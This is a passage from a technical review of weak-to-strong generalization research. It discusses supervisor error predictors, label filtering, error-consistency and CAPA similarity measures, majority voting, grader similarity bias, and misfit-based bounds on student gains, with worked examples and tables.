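The PGR makes some of these gains look small. For the Qwen3-14B student on multiple choice, random labels already give a PGR of 0.97, mainly because the student scored 79.4% before any training. The team therefore measures each method's improvement over the untrained student as a share of the improvement from clean labels. By this measure, random labels recover 87% and the trust function 101%.

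A simpler method, showing the supervisor five worked examples before measuring its confidence, came close to the trust function on multiple choice. The Qwen3-14B student reached 86.5% with this method, but the OLMo2-13B student reached 77.9%, well short of the 80.9% it reached with the trust function.

The multiple-choice results may be partly inflated, because the network may have trained on some of the questions it was later applied to. MMLU's auxiliary training split contains questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, and its size matches the roughly 100,000 training examples that the team mentions. The network's AUROC was at least 0.996 on the ARC and OpenBookQA question sets, but only 0.69 to 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA. For the OLMo2-13B student, about four-fifths of the advantage over random labels comes from OpenBookQA. On SciQ and SocialIQA, the trust function still beat random labels in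 all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

In chess, most of the filter's gain came from its choice of puzzles, not from removing wrong labels. Replacing the supervisor's moves on the selected puzzles with the recorded best moves changed about 5% of the labels. The Qwen3-14B student then scored 43.6%, slightly below the 44.1% it reached with the supervisor's moves. Both scores are higher than the 39.9% from clean labels on random puzzles. The small drop also suggests that some moves counted as errors were good alternatives. The chess engine Stockfish rated many of them above the recorded best move, so scoring an error predictor against the recorded moves is not fully reliable.

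### How many clean labels a trust function needs

With the smallest Qwen3 model as supervisor, the team varied the number of clean chess labels and measured the AUROC on 1,000 other puzzles:

| Clean labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 |

The errors were therefore far more predictable than a test with only 100 clean labels would have suggested. But these scores partly reflect answer checking, because the network reads the supervisor's activations after the supervisor has chosen a move. With activations from the end of the prompt, before the supervisor wrote anything, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.74. The lower figure better estimates how predictable the errors are from the puzzle, although the supervisor may already have represented its likely move by then.

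A trust function also doesn't transfer to very different tasks. One that the team trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, close to guessing. A developer needs clean labels for a task with a similar format, though the questions can be easier or better studied.

A developer who has clean labels for training a trust function could also train the student on them directly. The team's comparison with clean labels uses labels from the target task, and none of its baselines trains the student on the trust function's training data. It is therefore unclear whether training a trust function is the best use of the clean labels.

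More clean labels are necessary to choose a cutoff for the trust score. Suppose a developer wants at most 10% wrong labels among those she keeps, and measures the error rate $\hat{r}$ among $n$ checked labels above the cutoff. With 90% confidence, the true rate for a cutoff fixed in advance is at most

$$\hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{2n}}$$

Even if she finds no errors, she must check 116 labels above the cutoff to get this bound below 10%. With 3,000 clean labels for chess, the team found a cutoff that met the target and kept 16.1% of the supervisor's labels. But the team picked that cutoff after comparing many, which weakens the guarantee. When the team corrected for this, no cutoff met the target, although the error rate on new puzzles stayed below 10%.

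### Predicting what the student already knows

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, predict whether the strong student model already knows the answer, instead of whether the supervisor is wrong. They have the student answer questions that have clean labels, then train a classifier on the student to predict which ones it gets right. They call the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". When P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

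This approach could correct the patterned supervisor's errors without an error predictor, if the student can answer the hard No questions correctly and the classifier detects this. On questions the student can't answer, it still learns from the supervisor's label, even when that label is wrong. A trust function could filter those labels.

The classifier trained on ARC, a set of school science questions. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter one as student, the PGRs were as follows:

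| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's labels only | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Classifier trained but not used to choose labels | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

In the third row, the student was trained to predict P(IK) on clean ARC labels but still learned from all of the supervisor's labels. This produced about three-quarters of the improvement on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA, which suggests that much of the gain didn't come from choosing which labels to train on.

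The classifier also transferred unevenly across datasets. After training on ARC, its AUROC was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.48, which is no better than guessing. Training on GSM8K itself gave 0.69.

It is also unclear whether P(IK) measures only what the model knows. Lang, Huang and Li show six examples from the yes/no version of SciQ, three with a P(IK) above 99% and three with one below 14%. The proposed answer is correct in the first three and wrong in the other three, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. The classifier may partly be judging the proposed answer, though six examples are too few to tell.

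### What filtering costs

Filtering out suspicious labels can leave a student with no examples of the questions it most needs to learn. If a developer discards the patterned supervisor's labels for all 250 hard No questions, the remaining 750 labels are all correct, but every remaining hard question has the answer Yes. A student could still score 100% by generalising from its understanding of the task, but one that generalises from difficulty will answer Yes to hard No questions and score 75%, as it did without the filter.

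Reversing the labels of the hard No questions would be better, since 80% of them are wrong. This gives 200 correct labels and 50 wrong ones, so the student learns to answer No and gets every question right. Reversal works only for yes/no questions, and only when the predicted error rate is above 50%. A predictor that uses only the difficulty and the supervisor's label finds an error rate of 44% among hard questions labelled Yes. If the developer discards those 450 questions, the only hard ones left are 50 labelled No, which may push the student towards the opposite mistake.

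Real filters remove mostly hard items. On Omni-MATH, the trust function for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 supervisor kept 239 of the 335 easiest problems and only 14 of the 890 hardest. This seems to have harmed the Qwen3-8B student little, as it scored 26.6% on AIME, compared with 27.4% after training on clean labels.

The loss may have been larger for the OLMo2 chess students. About 93% of the labels the trust function kept were correct, but the OLMo2-13B student scored 13 points lower than it did with clean labels on random puzzles. So few wrong labels seem unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, the filter left out kinds of puzzles the student needed to practise, although the team did not test this.

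Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, filtered questions without training a predictor on clean labels. They sampled ten answers to each mathematics question from the supervisor and kept the question only if enough of the answers agreed. A stricter threshold gave more accurate labels, but on MATH it also reduced the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share of counting and probability questions from 10.8% to 4.3%.

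Filtering still helped a lot overall. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 supervised a 70-billion-parameter one, filtering raised the student's accuracy on MATH from 18.2% to 34.0%. It is less certain that too strict a threshold hurts accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 79.0% at a threshold of 50% to 80.3% at 70%, then fell to 80.1% at 80%, but a drop of 0.2 points is well within the noise for 1,319 test questions.

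To recover the discarded questions, Shi and colleagues had the trained student answer them, kept the answers on which it was consistent, and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the first threshold. On MATH, the best result rose by 1.2 points, or six of the 500 test questions. When they added all of the student's answers to the GSM8K training set, accuracy fell at three of the four thresholds and did not improve at the fourth.

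## Whether supervisors make the same mistakes

A developer can also look for a supervisor's errors by comparing its labels with a second supervisor's. If the two fail on different items, each can expose the other's mistakes, and a vote among several supervisors will remove many of those mistakes. If they fail on the same items, extra supervisors help little, and their agreement makes the wrong labels look more reliable. The same comparison can show how closely a small model's mistakes match those of the people it stands in for, or how much a supervisor and its student have in common before training.

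### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues measure shared mistakes with error consistency. It compares the error indicators of two labellers on the same items. The observed overlap, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate labellers always overlap a lot, because both are right most of the time. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is

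$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the overlap beyond chance, as a share of the largest possible overlap beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

This is Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, computed on whether each answer is right instead of on the answers themselves. At 0, the labellers' errors overlap as much as chance predicts. A positive value means they tend to fail on the same items, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different ones.

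If two scattered supervisors each make their 50 errors per group at random, then on average both are right on 640 of the 1,000 questions and both are wrong on 40, so they overlap on 68%. The overlap expected by chance is also $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$, so kappa is 0.

Two patterned supervisors are each wrong on a random 200 of the same 250 hard questions whose answer is No. Of those 250, both are wrong on about 160 and both are right on about 10. Both are right on the other 750 questions, so the overlap is 92%, and kappa is $(0.92 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.75$.

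On yes/no questions, two labellers agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so the overlap equals their raw agreement. A developer without clean labels would see the patterned pair agree on 92% of questions and the scattered pair on only 68%. If she assumed independent errors, she would estimate that the patterned supervisors are each 96% accurate. The patterned pair therefore looks better by raw agreement, even though its labels do a student more harm.

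Kappa is a rescaled covariance. With $e_1$ and $e_2$ as the two error indicators, a little algebra gives

$$c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}} = 2\,\text{Cov}(e_1, e_2)$$

If both labellers have the same error rate $\varepsilon$, kappa is the covariance divided by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is the ordinary correlation between their errors.

If two supervisors have the same probability of error as each other on each item and otherwise err independently, kappa also measures how strongly their errors depend on the item, without anyone having to train an error predictor. The covariance of their errors is then the variance of that probability across items. For the patterned pair, the probability is 80% in one group and 0% in the other three, so the variance is 0.12 and kappa is $0.12/0.16 = 0.75$.

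The third invented supervisor, which makes 100 errors on hard Yes questions and 100 on hard No questions, shows why a positive kappa needs careful interpretation. Two supervisors of this type have a kappa of 0.25, but only because both make their errors on hard questions. Among those questions, their errors are independent.

| Two supervisors of the same type | Overlap | Kappa, all questions | Kappa, hard questions only |
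|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 68% | 0 | 0 |
| Patterned | 92% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Third supervisor | 76% | 0.25 | 0 |

### Majority votes

Shared errors limit what a developer gains from asking several supervisors and taking the most common answer. With three scattered supervisors, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong on the same question, which has probability $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 10.4\%$. With three patterned supervisors, the probability that at least two are wrong on a hard No question is 89.6%. These are a quarter of all questions, so the majority is wrong on 22.4% of all questions, compared with 20% for a single supervisor.

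| Number of votes | Scattered: error rate | Patterned: error rate | Third supervisor: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 22.4% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 23.6% | 15.9% |
| Very many | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Voting amplifies whichever answer the supervisors give more often, so it helps on items where each supervisor is more likely to be right than wrong and hurts where each is more likely to be wrong. Giving the better supervisors more weight does not correct an error that all of them share.

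Kappa can sometimes reveal such items. If no item has an error probability above one half, two supervisors of the same type can have a kappa of at most

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

At an error rate of 20%, kappa can be at most 0.375 if no question usually gets a wrong answer. The patterned pair's kappa is 0.75, so a wrong answer must be the usual one on some questions. A pair with a low kappa may still have a few such questions.

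The error rates in the last row of the table match those of the students that learned the most common label in each group from one supervisor. Learning the most common label is in effect already a vote across similar questions, so buying more labels per item may help a student less than the improvement in label accuracy suggests.

Human labellers' errors can be fairly close to independent. In the relabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, each of the three sets of labels was wrong on about 17% to 18% of images, and the majority vote was wrong on 9%. If the errors were independent, about 44% of images would have at least one wrong label, but the actual figure was 40%. These figures imply an average kappa between the label sets of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. This is one easy task with ten familiar categories, though, and people may share many more errors when they judge work beyond their ability.

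### How far to trust a kappa

Kappa corrects for accuracy only in part. Two labellers with accuracies of 90% and 60% disagree on at least 30% of items, even if the better one errs only where the worse one does, so their overlap is at most 70%. The overlap expected by chance is 58%, so kappa cannot exceed $(0.70 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58) \approx 0.29$. If one labeller is perfect, kappa is 0 whatever errors the other makes. Accuracy also limits how low kappa can go. Two labellers who are both 80% accurate cannot have a kappa below −0.25.

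Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa using a model in which the second labeller copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and answers independently on the rest. If both have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied. The patterned pair behaves as if one supervisor had copied the other on 75% of the questions.

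When two labellers differ in accuracy, the amount of copying that a kappa value implies depends on which one copied the other. A kappa of 0.29 at accuracies of 90% and 60% could mean that the better labeller copied 25% of the other's results, or that the worse one copied 67%. The ambiguity disappears when the reference labeller is right on exactly half of the items, so Klein and colleagues recommend meeting this condition when researchers compare several models with people.

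Kappa is also noisy. When two equally accurate labellers err independently, the standard deviation of kappa is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ items, or 0.1 for 100 items and 0.03 for 1,000. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items. They suggest using at least 1,000 items per labeller and keeping accuracy near 75%, and never above 90%, because too few errors would be left to compare.

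The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means drawing items at random with replacement, recomputing kappa, and repeating this many times. In a reanalysis of a well-known comparison of 52 image classifiers with people, every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. People were still more consistent with each other than with the models, so the comparison's broader conclusion held.

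### People and models on the same images

Researchers have most often compared human and model errors directly in image recognition. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers at the time, on altered images such as silhouettes and line drawings. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were, although people were more accurate. On line drawings, and on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, consistency between networks and people was close to zero.

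*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 58 newer models, 19 participants and six kinds of artificial distortion. Human-model kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the caption of the results plot, but from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text. The best models were by then at least as accurate as the best participants on most distortions.

Kappas in this range mean people and models share some errors but far from all. If a person and a model are both 80% accurate, a kappa of 0.15 means the model repeats 32% of the person's errors, and a kappa of 0.45 means it repeats 56%. It would repeat 20% by chance.

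Kappa falls short of 1 partly because people and models differ in accuracy. The average participant was right on 47% of images and the best model on 67.5%, which caps their kappa at about 0.6. People also disagree with each other, but Li and colleagues could not measure how much, because each participant saw different images.

Two studies from 2026 include this human baseline. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed an existing set of distorted images and grouped the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. For almost all models, kappa was higher between two people than between a person and the model. The ranking of models changed with difficulty. On mildly distorted images, convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers (a newer type of image model) were, but on heavily distorted images they were further away. A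 single kappa for a mixture of easy and hard images would not show this change.

They also measured how often a person and a model choose the same category when both are wrong. On images with reduced contrast, labellers tended to fail on the same images but gave different wrong answers. Measured by error consistency alone, this would have looked like strong agreement.

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models with ten people on silhouettes. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, 30 had a lower kappa with people than people had with one another, with a median of 78% of the human level. Four commercial models reached the human level, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The test used only 80 images, so a few answers could change which models reach that level. These results do not conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, who tested older kinds of models.

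These results give some support to the worry that small models are imperfect stand-ins for people, since most models fail on partly different images than people do. But they don't show how much the errors differ on the text tasks used in weak-to-strong experiments, and they cover models of all sizes, not specifically small models fine-tuned as supervisors.

### CAPA

Goel and colleagues extend error consistency to language models with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which addresses two weaknesses. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a match, and it ignores confidence. For example, two models that give Yes probabilities of 49% and 51% count as disagreeing, while models at 51% and 99% count as agreeing.

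CAPA keeps the formula for kappa but changes both quantities in it. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities:

$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x)$$

The sums run over questions $x$ and answer options $o$. Chance agreement uses $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$, the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. It assumes that independent models spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With $m$ options per question,

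$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{m-1}$$

Suppose two supervisors answer four-option questions with full confidence and both get the same 20% of questions wrong. Their error consistency is 1. If they always choose the same wrong option, CAPA is also 1. If each picks a wrong option at random, they agree on 86.7% of questions, where chance would give 65.3%, and CAPA is 0.62. On yes/no questions with fully confident answers, CAPA equals error consistency, so the patterned pair would still score 0.75.

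Because CAPA uses probabilities, uncertainty also lowers it. Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate on yes/no questions and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Compared with a copy of itself, it has an observed agreement of 0.68, a chance agreement of 0.565 and a CAPA of only 0.26. A low CAPA can therefore mean that two models make different mistakes or that they are unsure of their answers. Reporting error consistency alongside CAPA would separate these two cases.

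### Similarity between supervisor and student

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether a student gains more from a supervisor that makes different mistakes. They paired four supervisors of about 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 yes/no tasks with the confidence loss. They measured CAPA between the supervisor and the student before this training, after fitting only a simple classifier on top of the student, whereas misfit can be measured only after training.

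Training raised students' accuracy more on tasks where they had less in common with the supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation came from differences in initial accuracy between supervisor and student, and it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for them.

On yes/no questions, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree. Suppose the supervisor is 79% accurate and the student 75%. If they disagree on 10% of questions, the supervisor is right and the student wrong on 7% of all questions. If they disagree on 20%, that share is 12%. More disagreement at the same accuracies therefore leaves the student more to learn, so we should expect some relationship.

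Random errors in the supervisor's labels can also lower similarity, and a student learns little from those errors. The correlation could therefore arise because the supervisor teaches the student something new or because the student ignores errors it does not share.

Some features of the experiment weaken the evidence:

- **Few independent observations.** Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs on the same task. The 180 training runs therefore count for much less than 180 observations. If they counted as only 15, one per task, a correlation of −0.35 would not be statistically significant.
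- **Excluded models.** The team dropped three small supervisors after some of their students got worse. This restricts the result to supervisors that were good enough to teach these students.
- **Confidence.** Models are less confident on difficult tasks, which lowers CAPA, and such tasks may also leave more room to improve. However, the team found the same trend with error consistency, which ignores confidence.

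The result suggests which tasks weak supervision will help with, but because of the first point, it does not show that a developer could do better on a given task by switching to a less similar supervisor.

### What students take from their supervisors

The experiment's average accuracies show how much of the available gain the students realised:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
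| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on clean labels | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the strong model trained on clean labels is right | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of $(82.5 - 79.2)/(86.3 - 79.2) = 46\%$. Goel and colleagues argue that the usual ceiling, here 86.3%, is too low because the supervisor correctly answers some questions that the strong model gets wrong even after training on clean labels. With 89.2% as the ceiling, the PGR falls to 33%.

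This higher ceiling is hard to interpret because coin flips would produce an even higher one. On yes/no questions, they would be right on half of the questions that the strong model misses, which would put the ceiling at about 93%. The supervisor was right on only about 21% of those questions, so the two models share most of the strong model's errors. No student could reach the higher ceiling without following the correct model when the two disagree.

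To see where the students' correct answers came from, the team divided the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether the strong model trained on clean labels was right. The shares of questions below are approximate and follow from the average accuracies.

| Supervisor | Strong model trained on clean labels | Share of questions | Accuracy of the supervisor's student |
|---|---|---|---|
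| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% |

In the second row, the student overcomes the supervisor's error using what it learned in pretraining, as Burns and colleagues proposed. In the third row, the student is right where the strong model trained on clean labels is wrong, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge the supervisor passed on.

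Not all of the 42.2% can come from the supervisor. Training the same model on a different random half of the clean data changed about 11% of its predictions, so the student would get some of these questions right by chance. The share it gets right by chance may be larger than 11%, since questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong are probably close calls. Even if all of the 42.2% came from the supervisor, the third row covers so few questions that it adds only about one percentage point to the student's accuracy, compared with about seven for the second row.

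The 12 model pairs also show what a student gives up when it resists its supervisor. The following averages cover all four supervisors:

| Student | Right where only the strong model trained on clean labels is right | Right where only the supervisor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 70% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 72% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74% | 38% |

The student that corrected the most supervisor errors also ignored the most answers that only the supervisor got right. With three students, this pattern is only suggestive, but we would expect it if students differ mainly in how closely they follow their supervisors.

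The students followed the supervisor more closely on the questions they had trained on than on new ones. Among the training questions, they got 56% of those that only the strong model trained on clean labels got right, and 59% of those that only the supervisor got right. On new questions they relied more on what they already knew, which suggests that they had memorised some of the supervisor's labels without learning a general rule.

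### Supervisors that grade answers

Shared mistakes also matter when a supervisor grades a model's answers instead of labelling examples, because a grader who would have made the same mistake is likely to accept it. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions, without access to the correct answers. They measured how similar each grader was to the models it graded on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

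Graders gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for the graded model's accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted 71% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but only 67% from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, even though the smaller Qwen was less accurate on the multiple-choice questions (41% versus 51%).

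In the example with the invented supervisors, the student of a patterned supervisor is 75% accurate, and the student of a scattered supervisor is 100% accurate. If another patterned supervisor grades both by comparing their answers with its own, it gives the first student 95% and the second 80%, so it ranks the worse student higher. A scattered grader gives them 65% and 80%, which are also wrong but rank the students correctly.

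A developer who uses one model to label training data and another to check the result should therefore choose two models with a low kappa. Choosing models from different companies may not be enough, because the graders' preference extended beyond their own model families.

### Do better models share more mistakes?

Finding models that make different mistakes may become harder as models improve. Goel and colleagues collected the answers of 130 language models to two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and computed each model's average similarity, measured by CAPA, to models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets and within individual subjects.

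The team made preliminary checks on the cause of the trend. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of it. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar data for that training. Models built on Mamba, an alternative to the standard transformer architecture, did not seem different enough to avoid the problem.

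Confidence may account for part of the increase, because more capable models tend to be more confident in correct answers and CAPA rises with confidence. The team reports consistent trends with other similarity measures, but the trend is clearer with CAPA, which would fit this explanation.

If the trend is real and continues, a panel of several strong models would remove fewer errors than one would expect from the number of models. The wrong answers the panel agrees on would also be the hardest for people to notice. But the data end with models available in early 2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the study cannot show whether the trend has continued.

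Goel and colleagues also stress that all their results about similarity are correlations. Showing that similarity itself reduces a student's gain or inflates a grader's scores would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that. Researchers could avoid part of this difficulty with artificial labels, by flipping the same number of clean labels in each set but varying how many of the flips fall on questions the student already gets wrong. Burns and colleagues came close to this when they placed errors on the questions where the strong model was least sure or most confidently correct, but they did not vary the overlap in steps.

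## Which errors the student can represent

The student in the running example can tell all four groups of questions apart, and scores 75% after training on the patterned supervisor's labels. A second student, trained on the same labels, represents the true answer but not the difficulty, so it cannot learn an error specific to hard questions. It scores 100% because it treats all 500 No questions alike and most of them are labelled No.

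A student can also do worse because it can't represent difficulty. Suppose a worse supervisor labels all Yes questions correctly but mislabels 240 of the hard No questions and 60 of the easy ones. Most No questions now have the wrong label, so the second student answers Yes to all of them and scores 50%. The first student still gets the easy No questions right and scores 75%.

Whether a student learns an error therefore depends on both the error and the student. A capable model probably represents something like difficulty, since Lang, Huang and Li could train a classifier on the student to predict which questions it gets right. But the patterned supervisor's errors depend on which questions are hard for the supervisor, and all 1,000 might be easy for a much stronger student. To copy the errors, that student would need to represent which questions are hard for its supervisor.

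### Misfit

Misfit measures how much the trained student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain assumptions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit.

They study models that predict a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. Each model has a fixed representation of the inputs from pretraining, and fine-tuning only fits a function on top of it, such as a linear layer. Let $g$ be the true function and $w$ the supervisor's. Among all the functions the student can express, training picks the function $s$ with the smallest average squared difference from $w$. That difference is the misfit, and the theorem states that

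$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-g)^2]}_{\text{student's error}} \;\leq\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(w-g)^2]}_{\text{supervisor's error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2]}_{\text{misfit}}$$

The theorem has two main assumptions. The student's set of functions must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Linear layers satisfy this. The set must also contain the true function $g$, an assumption known as realizability.

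The proof treats each function as a point and the average squared difference between two functions as their squared distance:

1. The student's functions form a convex set that contains $g$. Training finds the point $s$ in this set that is closest to $w$, which is the projection of $w$ onto the set.
2. Take a small step from $s$ towards $g$. Because the set is convex, the new point is still inside it, so it can't be closer to $w$ than $s$ is.
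3. If the angle at $s$ between the directions to $g$ and $w$ were less than 90 degrees, a small enough step would bring the point closer to $w$. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees.
4. In a triangle with such an angle at $s$, the squared length of the opposite side is at least the sum of the other two squared lengths. The opposite side runs from $w$ to $g$, so its squared length is the supervisor's error.

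In symbols, after a step of size $t$, the second point says that

$$t^2\,\mathbb{E}[(s-g)^2] + 2t\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-w)] \geq 0$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero shows that the second expectation can't be negative, which is the condition on the angle.

If we write Yes as 1 and No as 0, both invented supervisors have a squared error of 0.20. A student that can distinguish a group of questions from the rest predicts the average label in that group, such as 0.8 for the patterned supervisor's hard No questions.

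| Student represents | Supervisor | Misfit | Student's squared error | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and difficulty | Scattered | 0.16 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Answer and difficulty | Patterned | 0.04 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Answer only | Scattered | 0.16 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Answer only | Patterned | 0.12 | 0.08 | 100% |

In every row, the misfit and the student's squared error add up to 0.20. The inequality is an equality here because the student's functions form a linear space, in which sums and multiples of functions are also in the set, so the angle at $s$ is exactly 90 degrees.

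The second row shows that lower squared error does not imply higher accuracy. The student has a lower squared error than its supervisor (0.16 versus 0.20) but also a lower accuracy (75% versus 80%). The supervisor gives 200 completely wrong labels, while the student makes 250 predictions of 0.8, each with a smaller error but still on the wrong side of 0.5.

Burns and colleagues varied the type of error at fixed accuracy. Charikar and colleagues argue that the distinction between types of error doesn't arise in their own setting, because any misfit moves the student towards the truth. They are right about the direction, but the type of error still determines the size of the misfit. For the student that represents both answer and difficulty, the misfit is four times as large with the scattered supervisor as with the patterned one.

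### When the student cannot express the truth

The theorem's inequality can fail badly without realizability. Suppose a third student represents the difficulty of a question but not its answer. Trained on the patterned supervisor's labels, it predicts 0.5 for easy questions and 0.9 for hard ones. Its misfit is 0.17, so the inequality would imply a squared error of at most 0.03. Its actual squared error is 0.33, higher than the supervisor's.

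Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the bound in which the truth can be a small distance $\varepsilon$ from the student's best function and the student is trained on only $n$ labels. This adds error terms that scale with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $1/n^{1/4}$. Halving the second kind of term would require 16 times as many labels.

Their experiments started with artificial data from a randomly initialised neural network. The team tested a two-layer weak model and an eight-layer strong model on 100 tasks, and the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. This had to happen when the strong model was given the true representation, because linear functions form a flat space, which makes the equality exact apart from sampling and training error. The match also held when the strong model had learned an imperfect representation, which is more informative.

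The team then used real data on the physical properties of molecules. The strong model was MolBERT, a transformer pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs, and the supervisors were much smaller transformers pretrained for two. The gain again tracked the misfit, but the error terms were not always small. On one dataset, ESOL, subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error gave a negative number for four of the eight supervisors, which is impossible for a squared error. On another, Lipop, all eight students had errors between 1.07 and 1.24, which were 0.04 to 0.17 above the bound without error terms.

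Results on two text datasets, one of scored essays by English learners and one of French reviews of public services, largely followed the same trend. The match also held on artificial data when the team added a nonlinear function after the linear layer, which makes the student's set of functions non-convex.

When the team swapped the weak and strong models, the misfit matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor, rather than how much better. The supervisor was now close to the truth, so departing from its labels made the student worse. The same happened without a swap when the models were pretrained on only five tasks of 250 examples instead of ten tasks of 2,000, and the eight-layer model learned a worse representation than the two-layer one. A developer who measures a large misfit therefore can't tell whether the student improved unless she has reason to believe the student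 can represent the truth.

### Yes/no tasks and other losses

Most weak-to-strong experiments train models to choose between answers, using the cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to this case. They use Bregman divergences, a family of measures of how far one prediction is from another. Each comes from a convex function $\psi$ and equals the height of $\psi$ at $x$ above the tangent to $\psi$ at $y$:

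$$D_\psi(x, y) = \psi(x) - \psi(y) - \langle x - y, \nabla\psi(y)\rangle$$

With $\psi(x) = x^2$ this is the squared difference. Another choice gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities. A version of the triangle argument holds for the whole family, so a similar proof works. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a term that the student can't change, which gives

$$\text{CE}(g, s) \leq \text{CE}(g, w) - \text{KL}(s \,\|\, w)$$

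The result holds only if the student minimises $\text{KL}(s \,\|\, w)$, but ordinary training minimises $\text{KL}(w \,\|\, s)$. For questions that the student can't tell apart, it learns the average of the supervisor's probabilities under ordinary training, whereas minimising $\text{KL}(s \,\|\, w)$ averages the log-odds and so gives more weight to high-confidence labels.

Suppose the patterned supervisor gives Yes a probability of 90% on the 200 hard No questions it gets wrong and 10% on the 50 it gets right. The student then gives Yes a probability of 74% on all 250 after ordinary training, and 79% after the reversed version. The reversed version lowers the average cross-entropy on these questions from 1.863 for the supervisor to 1.555 for the student, and the difference of 0.308 is exactly the misfit. But the supervisor answered 50 of these questions correctly, and the student answers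 none of them correctly. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their theorem does not guarantee higher accuracy.

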